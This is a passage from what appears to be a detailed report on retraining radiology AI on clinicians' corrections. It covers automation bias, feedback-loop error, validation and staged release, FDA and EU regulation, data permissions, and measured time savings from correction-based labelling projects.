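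| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these ratings had been used for training, more than half of the very experienced readers' labels for the 12 wrongly marked mammograms would have been wrong. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that experience did not help when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding. This is a problem for a correction loop, which depends on people to notice what the model has missed.

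The table probably exaggerates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and the right ones may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. Users would also stop trusting a product fairly soon if it were wrong on 12 mammograms out of 40.

In a randomised experiment that the same review cites, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explaining the predictions did not reduce the loss. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Showing a second radiologist the first one's opinion may therefore be little safer than showing them the AI's.

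Having radiologists record their own answer before they see the AI's is more promising, since it at least preserves their unaided opinion. The students in the knee experiment did this and the AI still swayed them, but the researchers could see when that happened.

Automation bias raises the acceptance rate, so it looks like success in a log. Measuring it requires knowing which AI marks were wrong, and that depends on which labels are used as the reference. On the same 27 knee X-rays, the students accepted a wrong AI answer in 11.4% of cases by the dataset's labels and in 7.8% by the panel's.

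### Errors that never reach the log

Sporring says a correction exists only if the person sees the relevant part of the scan, pays attention to it, recognises the error and decides to mark it. Each condition keeps some errors out of the log. Suppose a model makes 100 errors (all the numbers here are invented). Radiologists open the scans that contain 80 of them, look carefully at 60, recognise 48 and mark 24. In the log, the other 76 look the same as correct annotations.

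The log also underrepresents the model's misses, because a missed nodule has no box to draw the radiologist's eye. Suppose the model draws 50 false boxes and misses 50 nodules, and radiologists correct 80% of the false boxes but only 30% of the misses. The log then contains 40 false boxes and 15 misses, so the model's main fault appears to be marking too much. Retraining on this log would probably increase the misses.

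If developers know these rates, they can weight the corrections by dividing each count by the share caught, which recovers the true totals of 50 false boxes (40/0.8) and 50 misses (15/0.3). But the log doesn't contain the rates. Sporring notes that knowing a scan was on the screen doesn't tell developers how likely the radiologist was to notice or mark an error in it. He also cites work showing that removing this kind of bias from the estimates doesn't necessarily produce a better deep model. Weighting can't recover types of error that nobody ever catches.

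Hospitals can widen the gap by how they divide the work. The 2026 review describes a simulation of breast screening, based on more than 280,000 mammograms, in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. A second person reads only the cases where the AI and the first reader disagree, which reduces second readings by up to 87%. The simulation indicated that screening would be as accurate as before. But if the AI and the first reader overlook the same cancer, nobody else looks at the mammogram, so there is no second reader to correct the mistake.

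### What happens over several versions

An uncaught error can survive retraining, because the new model learns from labels that contain it. A simple formula shows how this adds up:

next error = (1 − c) × current error + u,

where c is the share of errors that radiologists catch and u is the new error that appears in each round, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner. The formula assumes that every caught error disappears for good and every uncaught one stays.

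The error rate stops changing at u/c, where radiologists remove as much error as each round adds. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for two models that both start with 10% of their answers wrong. If u is 5%, the error rate settles near 7% when c = 0.7 and near 17% when c = 0.3.

| Round | Error, c = 0.7 | Corrections in log | Error, c = 0.3 | Corrections in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
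| 0 | 10.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 5.6% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.2% | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| Eventually | 7.1% | 5.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% |

Retraining improves the first model and makes the second one worse. Yet radiologists correct the second model less often until the end, when they correct 5% of each model's answers. A hospital that judged its AI by the number of corrections would prefer the worse model. If radiologists at the first hospital grew complacent and c fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the correction rate would immediately drop from 5.0% to 2.1%, which would look like an improvement.

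Simulations with real patient records show similar behaviour. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used data on about 31,000 intensive-care patients and a model that predicts death. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care and the patient then dies. The death is recorded as the patient's outcome, so the wrong prediction looks correct in the data used to train the next version of the model.

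When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate started at 20% and rose with every update. This is the c = 0 case in the formula, where the error never settles. The rate rose more slowly when the doctors sometimes used their own judgement. The model's AUROC stayed almost flat throughout, because the model still ranked the patients in nearly the same order even as more of them crossed the threshold. In one of the tests, a model that was never updated did better than one updated on the contaminated labels.

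In a second set of simulations, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that become labels: raising the model's threshold and having people correct half of the false alarms at random. Random correction preserved the model better. A higher threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some confident ones. This is a good argument for human correction, but real radiologists don't catch errors at random.

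Keeping the old training data also helped in both papers. When the model's errors got into the labels, updating only on the most recent data was among the worst choices, although it is often the best way to adapt to a change such as a new computer system. Mixing in old cases therefore protects against these label errors as well as forgetting.

Software was poor at finding the contaminated labels. On one of two datasets, none of the three methods tested in the 2022 paper did better than chance. Discarding every new case that the model had called positive worked best on the intensive-care data, but it would be a poor choice in radiology because it would discard all the boxes that radiologists had rejected.

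Errors are much easier to correct in radiology than in these simulations. A nodule is still on the scan after the model misses it, so a later reader can correct the label. But a wrong prediction of death can change what happens to the patient, and then nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied a system that hospital wards in Toronto use to warn that a patient is about to deteriorate. Correct warnings can contaminate the retraining data, because when doctors save a patient in time, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) had described this effect in theory. The team checked 100 consecutive alerts to see how often they changed the outcome, then simulated retraining with rates in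 that range. Each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Leaving out patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate seemed to help.

Average accuracy can rise while a model's bias gets worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated 90 rounds of retraining on small everyday pictures, with the model labelling 50% or 80% of the new ones. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 1.6 percentage points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold. But the model also became more likely to label other things as dogs, and this bias grew faster when more of the pictures were model-labelled. In radiology, AI marks that the software accepts automatically are also model-labelled data.

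None of these studies followed radiologists' corrections through several versions of a model, so the real values of c and u are unknown. In the prostate experiment, corrections closed about two-thirds of the gap, which is a rough guide for outlines. For missed findings, c could be much lower.

### Blind reading, double reading and biopsy

A hospital can estimate c by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without the AI's marks. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions before they see the prediction and again immediately after. They suggest doing this for a random fraction of patients to keep the extra work manageable.

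A sample of 300 scans, with one answer per scan, would be enough for the hospital to tell the two situations in the table apart. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the model is wrong 7% of the time and about 4 points if it is wrong 17%. At ten minutes per scan, the reading would take 50 hours. If the blind readers find 40 errors and the ordinary log contains corrections for 12 of them, c is about 0.3.

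A random sample contains few rare findings. If one scan in 100 contains a nodule, 300 random scans will contain about three. The hospital can include more high-risk patients and adjust the results for this. But it still has to choose some patients at random, including ones in whom neither the AI nor the first radiologist found anything, because only those patients' scans can reveal findings that both missed. Developers can also keep part of the sample out of training and use it in the release test.

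Double reading catches errors that one reader makes and the other does not. If two readers each overlook 20% of nodules and their misses are independent, the pair misses only 4%. But some nodules are harder to spot than others. If each reader overlooks 5% of the easier half and 35% of the harder half, each still misses 20% overall, but the pair misses 6.25%. Showing both readers the same AI marks would make their errors even more alike.

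The order of reading therefore matters. In another breast-screening programme described in the 2026 review, two people read each mammogram first. The AI then checked the ones they had cleared, and an arbitrator looked at any it flagged. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women. This order also suits retraining, because the first two opinions are independent of the AI and can expose its misses. However, it takes much more of the radiologists' time than using the AI as the second reader.

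A biopsy can show whether a lung nodule is cancer when additional radiologists can't, because the pathologist's report doesn't depend on how the nodule looked on the scan or what the AI suggested. But doctors order biopsies mostly for findings that somebody has already noticed. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and the AI and the radiologist both find the same 80. If only those 80 have biopsies, the AI appears to have found every cancer. A nodule that a radiologist wrongly rejects usually isn't biopsied either, so the mistaken rejection stays in the training set.

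Follow-up can fill part of this gap, because some of the 20 missed cancers will show up on later scans or in a cancer registry. Developers can then mark on the first scan what everyone overlooked. This may take years, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model several times and some patients will have moved away. Neither method helps much with outlines. A biopsy can show that a nodule is cancer but not where its edge is on the scan, so the best available check is still to have several people outline the same structure without a draft.

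## Testing, approving and releasing the retrained model

Retraining can make a model worse, and developers who look only at the correction log may not notice. A careful team therefore compares the new version with the current one on a held-out test set. Scans that several people have read without seeing any AI marks are good for this. The team also runs the new version on live scans without showing radiologists the results, releases it in stages and keeps the old version ready to restore.

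### Keeping the test set out of the loop

Developers should split their cases into training and test sets by patient. Two CTs of the same person taken a year apart look alike, so a model trained on one will tend to do well on the other. The right answers in the test set should not come from corrected AI drafts, because corrected outlines stay close to the draft and would favour the model version that drew it. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that test scans generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.

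A test set loses some of its value each time developers use it. Suppose 20 candidate versions would each find 90% of nodules in the long run, and the team tests them all on the same 200 nodules. If their misses were independent, the best candidate would score about 94% by luck. Versions of one model share many of their misses, so the real effect is smaller, but the winning score would still be too high. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Makers could add fresh cases for each release and tell the training team only whether the model passed.

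### A better average and a worse scanner

In this invented example, most of the corrections came from scans made on scanner A. Both versions of the nodule detector place the same number of false marks.

| Scanner | Nodules in test set | Found by current version | Found by retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 340 (85%) | 368 (92%) |
| B | 100 | 85 (85%) | 74 (74%) |
| Both | 500 | 425 (85%) | 442 (88.4%) |

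Overall sensitivity rises by 3.4 percentage points, but on scanner B it falls by 11. On that scanner, the retrained version misses 14 nodules that the current version finds, and finds three that the current version misses. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the change on scanner B is a loss of 3 to 19 points.

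The team should write its release rule before it sees any results. The rule could require that overall sensitivity rises and that, for each important group of patients or scanners, the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 5 points. The retrained version fails this rule on scanner B, so the team should not release it there. The developers could add more scans from scanner B to the training data and try again. They could also release the new version for scanner A alone, if the software can choose a version by scanner and the regulator's approval allows it.

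A rule that blocked only statistically significant losses would be too weak, because a worse model could pass if the test was small. With just 20 nodules from scanner B, the current model might find 17 and the retrained one 15. Sensitivity would fall by 10 percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the retrained model would pass.

The stricter rule needs a lot of data. If the two versions are equally good but disagree on 10% of nodules, the test set needs about 310 nodules from scanner B to give the new version an 80% chance of passing. With ten separate groups of that size, its chance of passing on all of them would be about 11%. Developers therefore have to choose a few groups where a decline is likely or especially dangerous, and collect enough cases from those.

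Small losses can also add up over several releases. If the rule allows a loss of 2 points per update and five updates each lose 1.5, every version passes when compared with the previous one, but sensitivity has fallen by 7.5 points. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as the latest one, which would reveal the total loss.

### Silent running, staged release and a way back

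During silent running, also called shadow mode, the new version processes live scans, but radiologists see only the current version's marks. This exposes faults that a curated test set can hide, such as slow results or picking the wrong series of images. If the two versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 chest CTs, radiologists can review those 40 without knowing which version made which mark. The signed reports are a poor substitute because the radiologists who wrote them had seen the current version's marks. The team should also review a random sample of the other 960 scans, since both versions can miss the same nodule.

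Silent running can't show how radiologists will react to the new marks, so the next step is to release the version to one hospital or a few readers. This stage should last longer if the team wants to find rarer faults. The hospital has to process about 3,000 scans to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one scan in 1,000, and somebody still has to recognise the fault when it occurs. At 200 scans a day, processing that many takes 15 days.

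To return quickly to the previous version of the model, the hospital needs that version still installed, a trigger agreed in advance and a named person who can make the decision. Going back does not correct reports that radiologists have already signed. If each AI mark is stored with the version number of the model that made it, the hospital can find the patients' scans that the faulty version processed and have someone read those scans again.

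Even a more accurate version can mislead radiologists when they compare a new scan with one the old version measured. If the new version draws nodules 5% wider in every direction, an unchanged nodule appears to have grown by 16% in volume. Running the new version on the earlier scan too removes this false growth. The FDA asks makers whether they will rerun old data this way and tell users about clinically significant differences.

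### Why makers lock their models

All these tests apply to one fixed version of the model. If the model kept learning in the clinic, its test results would soon apply to a version that no longer existed. Keeping the model fixed also lets a hospital reproduce a mark the model made last year, and lets the maker support one version instead of hundreds.

Nearly all radiology AI in the US reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker generally has to file a new submission for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily be such a change.

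Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt certain kinds of radiology software from this review. The agency refused, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It pointed out that a company can hold a clearance without having experience in the processes used to develop the device, and suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead.

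### What a change control plan allows

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker describes future changes before it makes them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission. The agency's 2024 guidance recommends three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 version, which is the current one, keeps them:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether all sites will get the same version.
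- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect and label data, retrain, test and inform users. It includes the pass marks for each test.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical products, including software that moves chest X-rays up the reading list if a feeding tube seems to be in the wrong place. The plan for this software covers use with additional X-ray machines and retraining on new X-rays to reach a stated sensitivity. The maker can release both changes if they pass the planned tests. If the maker also trains the software to detect pneumothorax, it needs a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate.

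In a second example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of deciding the right answer. This departs from the plan, so the maker needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, a maker whose plan specified labels agreed on by three radiologists probably couldn't switch to corrections that individual radiologists made in the clinic.

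If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and not release the version. A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

The guidance is not binding, but the FDA has made similar requirements compulsory for one kind of radiology software. Its order *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) took effect on 17 June 2026. The order grew out of the FDA's 2023 decision on a Caption Health program that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Makers of such software must use an independent test set with enough cases from each important subgroup to calculate a separate confidence interval for it. They must also publish a version history and explain how users will learn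 of changes.

### Retraining on one hospital's corrections

A plan can cover local retraining. The FDA accepts that a maker may want different versions at different sites, as with the ventilator software. The plan must state which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling must describe the version each site has. The FDA will also consider plans that let software install updates automatically, but it regards these as more complex and suggests firm limits on what such updates may change.

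Testing a local version is harder. The FDA generally wants test scans from sites that supplied no training data, but a model tuned to one hospital must be tested on that hospital's scans. The maker would need to justify the exception and keep the hospital's training and test patients strictly apart. A single hospital may also take years to collect the 310 nodules per scanner in the earlier example. For many products, pooling corrections from several hospitals and releasing one version to all of them will be more practical.

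### How many products have a plan

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* includes 34 devices with predetermined change control plans, 22 of which were cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involve retraining on more data, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. The review's summary of its findings does not specifically mention any plan to retrain on users' corrections. But a plan to retrain on "new data" could include corrections, so some makers may already have permission to use them without having advertised it.

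The number of plans is small but growing. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at AI devices of all kinds that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices (5.4%), according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted 12 more AI authorisations that mentioned a plan. For all medical devices, Allyn reports FDA medical officer Krishna Juluru as saying that the agency had received more than 350 submissions with plans and authorised more than 110 devices.

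Hospitals can learn only part of what these plans contain. The radiology review scored the public summaries for completeness on a scale of 0 to 8, and they averaged 5. None described continuous performance monitoring or a decline in performance that would trigger retraining. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the product summary.

Radiologists may not notice an update either. Dabek and colleagues found that, of the plans that included a way of notifying users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a notice in the software. A radiologist who has learned to discount a certain kind of mark because it is often false could keep discounting it after an update has fixed the problem.

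### The European rules in late 2026

Radiology AI needs a CE mark under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. For most of these products, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence and generally has to approve significant later changes.

The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes how these devices stayed in the high-risk class during this year's negotiations over the Act.

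Two provisions of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter especially for correction loops. Article 43 allows makers of continuously learning AI to plan changes in advance, much as the FDA does. Changes included in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Article 15 requires these makers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, which can happen when radiologists accept a model's mistakes.

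These duties do not yet apply to radiology AI. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). A Council statement, which the EU's diplomatic service published in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates:

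| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Radiology software belongs in the second row even when a hospital buys it separately from a scanner, because the software is itself a medical device.

Some of the duties may never apply in their current form. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the products covered. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed a wider reform that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

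The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the MDR/IVDR reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee has nevertheless backed a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica reported on 25 November in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos sanitarios* (2026) that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a final text, so a maker planning updates for 2028 can't yet be sure which rules those updates will have to meet.

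### Who answers for a model that a hospital retrains

A maker that retrains its own product remains responsible for it, but a hospital that retrains the product itself may take over that responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that could affect its compliance.

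European hospitals may also make devices for their own patients without a CE mark if they meet the general safety requirements, document the work and can show that no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. They cannot pass the device on to a separate organisation. A hospital that wants a slightly better nodule detector could find it hard to show that existing products don't meet its patients' needs.

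In the US, the FDA authorises a change control plan for a particular manufacturer's device. A hospital that retrains the product without the manufacturer's involvement probably can't rely on that plan. In any country, the hospital would need staff who can run the release tests and withdraw a bad version, and few radiology departments are likely to have them.

### Who may use the scans and the corrections

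The US privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals use identifiable records to improve their own care. A hospital usually has to remove identifying details or get patients' permission before giving scans to a company for product development. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, so a hospital needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as scientific research, to use them.

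Under the Digital Omnibus, hospitals and other users of high-risk AI also gain permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. A hospital might use this to check whether a retrained model does worse for one ethnic group. This provision does not give the hospital general permission to train models on patients' scans.

Permission to use the scans does not automatically cover the radiologists' corrections. The hospital's contract with the maker should state whether the maker may train on the corrections or use them in other products, and what happens to them when the contract ends. Under the GDPR, a correction that includes a radiologist's name is also that radiologist's personal data.

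If patients later withdraw their consent, developers can leave their scans out of the next training set, but this doesn't remove the scans' influence from models already trained on them. Developers can at least identify the affected models from the list of cases saved with each version.

### What makers and hospitals do now

At the European congress session that Carey covered, Hugh Harvey said that only some AI makers make it easy for radiologists to report a wrong result. He argued that makers who can't take reports on individual cases directly should collect them through PACS companies or the marketplaces that supply AI to hospitals.

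At the same session, Sergey Morozov described a more ambitious system, in which software tracks how often radiologists and the AI agree and alerts a person to review any change in the pattern. It could even start retraining automatically, which would be fairly safe if the new version still had to pass the release tests before anyone used it. Morozov also wants each hospital to have a committee with the power to withdraw a product.

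Such alarms need enough data. If radiologists judge 100 marks a week and normally reject 8% of them, the weekly number of rejections will usually vary between 3 and 13 by chance. A real rise to 12% would be hard to detect in one week but fairly clear after two or three months.

Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry, collects AI results from many sites for comparison with radiologists' reports. When agreement falls at a hospital after an update, the hospital can use the registry to see whether it also fell elsewhere. The new version is the more likely cause if agreement fell everywhere, but a drop at only one hospital may have a local cause, such as a new scanner setting.

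So far, commercial products make little visible use of corrections. In 2025, Luo and colleagues knew of few if any products designed for active learning, and they noted that makers disclose little about how they develop their products. They cited a finding that only 36% of commercial products had support from peer-reviewed studies. The change plans counted in 2026 show that more makers intend to retrain, but they are not evidence of more active learning, because a maker can retrain on scans it has bought and had its own staff label, without using corrections from the clinic. Some makers may also use active learning in-house to choose which scans to label, but a hospital would know only if the maker told it.

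## Measured effects on model quality and radiologists' time

Most of the evidence on correction loops comes from research teams building datasets. Few hospitals have measured the effects of retraining a product in clinical use on its users' corrections. The research teams usually report how well the final model performs, or how much faster correcting an AI outline is than drawing one by hand. A loop can do well on both measures and still be a poor use of radiologists' time, because the same hours spent outlining new scans from scratch might have produced an equally good model.

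### XpertLoop

*Impact on cost and expert time of data-efficient deep learning* (Jaiswal, Rinneburger and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger attempts to measure time and model quality together. Its system, XpertLoop, trains a new model from scratch after each batch of corrections. Sporring, who examined the study in detail, reports that it used 1,941 CT and MRI scans from ten datasets and trained 57 models.

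Jaiswal and colleagues compared random selection of scans with a rule that combines size and entropy. On the organs they report, the model reached strong performance in fewer loops with the combined rule. Entropy alone sometimes did worse than random selection, and how well each rule worked depended on the dataset.

Fewer loops may not mean fewer hours, because the chosen scans may take longer to correct. The team also used the test set to help decide when to stop, ending a loop once the average Dice score on the test scans improved by less than 2%. If one round scores well by luck, the next will seem to add little and the team will stop there. Scans that weren't used in this decision would give a fairer final score.

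In the timing experiment, one radiologist per task outlined some scans by hand and corrected the model's outlines on others. Correcting took up to 90.3% less time for kidneys and up to 48.2% less for tumours, and neither saving is likely to be due to chance. Kidneys probably benefit more because they look similar from one patient to the next, so a good draft needs little editing. These are the best results, though, and each reflects only one radiologist's speed. The team randomly assigned different scans to each method, but some of the difference in time could still come from how hard the scans were.

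The financial savings are much less certain. For tumours, Jaiswal and colleagues estimated a saving of $5.63 per examination, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09. The interval comes from assumptions about wages and working times, so it doesn't cover differences between radiologists. The estimate also leaves out the cost of developing and running the system. If that came to $20,000 (an invented figure), a hospital would need about 3,550 examinations to recover it at $5.63 each.

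### Why late savings are not whole-project savings

The radiologists in the XpertLoop timing experiment corrected outlines from an optimised model. Someone had to produce that model's training data earlier, when its drafts were worse or did not exist. The 90.3% figure therefore applies to the work that remains after most of the training is done.

RootPainter3D, the study in which one physician corrected 933 heart outlines, has the same problem. Sporring reports that the last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, 71% less than the 421 seconds needed by hand. The corrected outlines closely matched manual ones, with an average Dice score of 0.952 in 20 comparisons. The timer included time spent inspecting the scan but left out pauses of 20 seconds or more, some of which the physician may have spent thinking.

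The total time saved over all 933 hearts depends on how quickly the time per heart fell. This table uses the real start and end points, but the paths between them are hypothetical.

| Time per heart | Total hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 421 seconds throughout (all by hand) | 109 | None |
| 122 seconds from the first heart | 32 | 71% |
| Falls steadily over the first 100 hearts, then stays at 122 seconds | 36 | 67% |
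| Falls steadily over all 933 hearts | 70 | 36% |

A slow start reduces the overall saving more in a short project than in a long one. On the third row's path, a team that needed only 100 hearts would save 36%. The saving could be lower if the first drafts were so bad that correcting them took longer than starting again. MONAI Label reported a tenfold speed-up in the last stage but a saving of about 19% over the whole project.

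*A Primer for Utilizing Deep Learning and Abdominal MRI Imaging Features* (2024), a guide to measuring polycystic kidneys, describes starting with a few hand-labelled cases, training a preliminary model and correcting its output on more patients. Corrections become quicker in later rounds because the model's drafts improve, as teams that work this way expect.

Corrections can't keep getting quicker forever, because somebody still has to look at each outline. Sporring cites a 2019 experiment by Benenson, Popov and Ferrari in which 100 full-time annotators corrected outlines of objects in everyday photographs. Looking at an outline and deciding to leave it alone took about four seconds. The annotators returned to the same outlines three times, and the average time per round rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. On a 3D scan, the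 minimum is much higher than four seconds because the radiologist has to scroll through the slices.

The time to draw an outline by hand also needs to be measured. Benenson and colleagues measured 34 seconds per corrected outline and compared that with 108 seconds for drawing one by hand, but they had estimated the second figure from an older project.

*Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* (2025) reports that a tool called HybridMS saved two radiologists about 82% of their time on standard cases and 60% on difficult ones, but its figures are inconsistent. The radiologists timed themselves with and without the tool. For standard cases, one passage gives 10 to 15 minutes by hand and about 2.5 minutes with the tool, while another gives 8 to 10 minutes by hand and about 30 seconds with the tool, a saving of about 94%. The 30 seconds is the time they took to approve drafts they did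 not correct. For difficult cases, the reported times of 10 to 15 minutes by hand and 2 to 3 minutes with the tool imply a saving of about 80%, not 60%. The paper calls the test preliminary, and it is hard to conclude more from it than that the tool was faster.

The time savings may not come from retraining. Sporring describes a 2026 preprint by Dendukuri, Jogan and colleagues, in which two trained annotators labelled surgical videos. They took an average of 6.34 minutes per video by hand, 3.56 minutes in a correction loop, and 1.60 minutes with SAM 2, the general-purpose outlining model. The annotation tools also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. But a team considering a loop should first check whether an existing interactive tool already saves most of the time.

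### Datasets built by repeated correction

Some of the best-known collections of outlined scans relied on AI drafts. For *TotalSegmentator* (2023), Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues outlined 104 structures on 1,204 CT scans. They trained a preliminary model on the first five patients, then corrected its outlines on more patients and retrained it after 20 and 100. People reviewed every scan and corrected the outlines where they thought necessary. The final model had a Dice score of 0.943 on its test scans.

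That is strong evidence that repeated correction and retraining can produce a useful model from a small set of initial annotations. It is weaker evidence about the model's accuracy, because the reference outlines for the test scans came from the same process, and testing a model against corrected drafts tends to overstate its accuracy.

AbdomenAtlas relied even more heavily on AI. The review *Towards more precise automatic analysis* (2024) describes Qu and colleagues' method for building it as active learning for labelling organs. Several models outlined eight structures, including the liver, spleen, kidneys and pancreas, and software directed annotators to the most prominent errors. Qu and colleagues report that annotating 8,448 CT scans this way took three working weeks, and that an experienced annotator using conventional methods would have needed up to 1,600 weeks.

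Three weeks of 40 hours is 120 hours, or 51 seconds per scan for all eight structures. In that time, people can have changed only a small share of the outlines. If a proper correction takes 15 minutes per scan (an invented figure), 120 hours is enough for 480 scans, or 6% of the collection. The other 94% would be uncorrected model output. That may be adequate for the liver, which current models outline well, but the dataset's size is a poor measure of how much human judgement it contains.

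The 1,600 weeks is a generous estimate. It works out at about 57 minutes per structure, close to the top of the 30 to 60 minutes that Qu and colleagues give as the usual range. At 30 minutes per structure, the saving would be about 800 weeks, which is still large.

For MedSAM2, Ma and colleagues used the loop to outline 5,000 lesions on CT, 3,984 liver lesions on MRI and about 250,000 frames of heart ultrasound. They report that it cut manual work by more than 85%. For CT, the baseline was the time one radiologist took to outline five mostly large lesions by hand. There is less time to save on small lesions, as Hi-Seg showed, so the saving on a typical mix of lesions may be lower.

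All three projects would be easier to judge if developers routinely published the share of AI outlines that people changed, by structure and by round. A low share can mean the drafts were good or the reviewers rushed. Outlining a random sample of the unchanged scans again from scratch would help show which.

### Smaller projects and their final scores

Gregory, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Instance-Level Segmentation of Kidney and Liver Cysts*, used a retraining loop for the tedious job of labelling individual cysts on CT scans. Patients with polycystic kidney disease can have hundreds of cysts, and the number helps to predict how fast their kidneys will fail. The team trained one model for kidney cysts and another for liver cysts, each in three stages with 25, 60 and 80 scans. Two trained annotators labelled the cysts, and an expert radiologist checked the labels.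 The kidney training set eventually contained 15,820 cysts.

On 20 test scans, the kidney model's Dice scores against the two readers were 0.83 and 0.85, while the readers scored 0.89 against each other. For liver cysts, the model scored 0.72 and 0.68 against the readers, who scored 0.70 against each other. Gregory and colleagues conclude that the models agreed with the readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. They cite the correlation between cyst counts, which for kidneys was 0.96 between the two readers and also 0.96 between the model and the readers' average.

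The model's kidney cyst counts were 31% to 36% lower than the readers' counts on average. The correlation between them was still high because the model undercounted by a similar proportion in every patient. Compared with the more closely checked reader, it matched 1,836 cysts one to one and missed 1,876. These misses barely lower the Dice score because small cysts contain few voxels. In a further round of corrections, the annotators would do better to add missed cysts than to tidy the edges of large ones.

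Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) started with more hand-drawn outlines in *CT–based AI score associates with perioperative outcomes in nephron–sparing surgery*. A senior radiologist and a senior urologist outlined kidneys and tumours on 50 scans, and a model trained on those scans then drafted outlines for another 400. Four junior radiologists corrected the drafts, the two seniors reviewed them, and the process went through several rounds. The final model had Dice scores of 0.95 for kidneys and 0.80 for tumours.

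The team then divided all 450 scans at random into training, validation and test sets, so about 80 of the 90 test scans would have reference outlines that began as drafts from earlier versions of the model. The kidney score may partly measure how closely the final model agrees with those earlier versions. Outlining the 90 test scans by hand would have avoided this, but it would have required the manual work that the loop was meant to save.

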